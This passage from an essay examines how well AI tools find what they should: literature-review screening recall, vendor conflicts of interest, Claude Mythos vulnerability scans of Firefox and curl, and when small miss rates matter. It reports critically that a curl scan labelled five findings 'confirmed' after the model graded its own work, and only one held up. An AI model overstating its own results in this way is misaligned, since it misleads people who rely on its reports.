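*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review* covered many more subjects. Its abstract-screening test used 108 reviews with 931 relevant papers, and the AI workflow kept 96.9% of them. A separate test of the search stage found an average recall of 95.0%. If losses at the two stages were independent, about 92% of relevant papers would remain after both, and the system could lose more when it reads the full papers. Elicit, which sells an AI screening tool, advertises a similar 97% sensitivity for abstracts. A buyer should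 ask which reviews that figure comes from and whether it includes the search.

Other tools rank documents and leave people to decide how far down to read. Sung (2026) tested whether reviewers could safely stop after the top-ranked abstracts, using Cochrane reviews whose included studies were already known. One tool, ASReviewLab, ranked 89% of the 419 included publications among its first 500 abstracts. A team that read only those 500 would have missed the other 46 publications.

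Independent tests are still scarce. Flemyng (2025), writing for a joint group of Cochrane and three other research organisations, warned that developers of AI tools often have commercial interests, disclose little about their tools' limitations and do not validate them properly. Cochrane has begun its own study of two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and expected results in the latter part of 2026. Even this study is connected to a vendor. Gartlehner discloses in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that RTI International, one of his institutions, bought equity in Nested Knowledge in 2024, though he has no personal financial ties to either tool.

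### AI searches for security flaws

In April 2026, Mozilla announced that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox web browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that its team had so far found "no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find that this model can't". It concludes that defenders will finally be able to find all the defects.

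The 271 discoveries show that the model can find many flaws in a program that experts had already searched carefully, but not how many it missed. Mozilla could partly test the comparison with people by collecting vulnerabilities that people had found without the model, running the model on the code from before the repairs, and counting how many it found. To support the claim about categories, the collection would need to include examples of every known kind. Matching human researchers would still not mean finding every defect, because they also miss some.

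A scan of curl, a program that transfers data over networks, produced a very different result. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, received a report in May 2026 from someone who had used Mythos to examine 178,000 lines of code. As he recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team upheld one, of low severity. Three were false alarms, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

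The report's long coverage statement named all the minor protocols, all the authentication methods, connection reuse and many other parts of the code. At most, this is a claim that the model processed those parts. "Confirmed" meant that the model had looked at the code again, so the same model both searched and graded.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that experts disagreed over whether the result reflected curl's robust code or the model's limits. The scan could not settle this, because a perfect search of code with one flaw and a poor search of code with 18 flaws can produce the same findings.

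People later found more vulnerabilities in the code. In early June, a security engineer spent a week on it, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. The curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026. The next release, on 24 June, disclosed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project according to Stenberg's email of 26 June 2026. One of them was 25 years old, according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026), so it was already present when Mythos examined the code.

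If all 18 flaws were present during the scan, its recall was at most 1 in 18, or about 6%. This comparison puts Mythos at a disadvantage because it compares one scan with weeks of work by many researchers using various tools, and some of the flaws may have entered the code after the scan. The scan might also have found more with different prompts or further runs.

Stenberg had written in May that the scan had not found the last bugs, and he hoped to repeat such scans until they stopped finding new problems. As with fuzzing, though, a series of scans that found nothing would not put an upper limit on the number of flaws those tools can't find.

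### Is a small miss rate enough?

People who use these tools may reply that they don't need a guarantee about every case. If the law firm's tool misses at most 0.6% of change-of-control clauses, the lawyers can accept that rate, whether or not there are some clauses the tool would always miss.

They are right when each miss does little harm, no small group of cases matters much more than the rest, and future contracts resemble the sample. If the client only wants to know how many of its contracts have the clause, missing 60 out of 10,000 changes the count by 0.6%. Human reviewers would probably miss some too, so insisting on a proof would waste money.

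A small miss rate can still be unacceptable when a few items determine the conclusion. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, first screened 1,743 records with a fixed set of rules. A second procedure gave different results for 250 of them, and checking those recovered three eligible studies. These were less than 0.2% of the records, but two of them were among the more consequential studies in the review. A citation search then found two more eligible studies. The review treats this as a sign, but not proof, that few remain.

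The otto-SR study also shows that extra studies can change a review's results. It recalculated the results of the 12 Cochrane reviews from the verified set of studies. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result, and one lost its statistically significant result.

Misses can also be concentrated in one group of contracts. The 60 contracts that the tool misses might all come from one supplier, whose standard form puts the clause in an appendix. If the sale of the company depends on that supplier, the misses could do serious harm even at a rate of 0.6%. The firm can guard against this by testing each important group separately. Finding the clause in all 500 contracts tested from a group gives the same 0.6% limit for that group, but testing ten groups this way would require 5,000 labelled contracts.

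The firm can't draw a separate sample from a group that nobody has thought of. The original random sample still offers some protection, because a group that the tool always misses can make up at most about 0.6% of the contracts with the clause. But the sample doesn't help the firm find the group or judge how important it is.

An average is least useful when someone is deliberately looking for the misses. Mozilla points out that an attacker needs only one weakness. If a search finds 297 of the 300 vulnerabilities in a program, its miss rate is 1%, but three vulnerabilities remain for an attacker to find.
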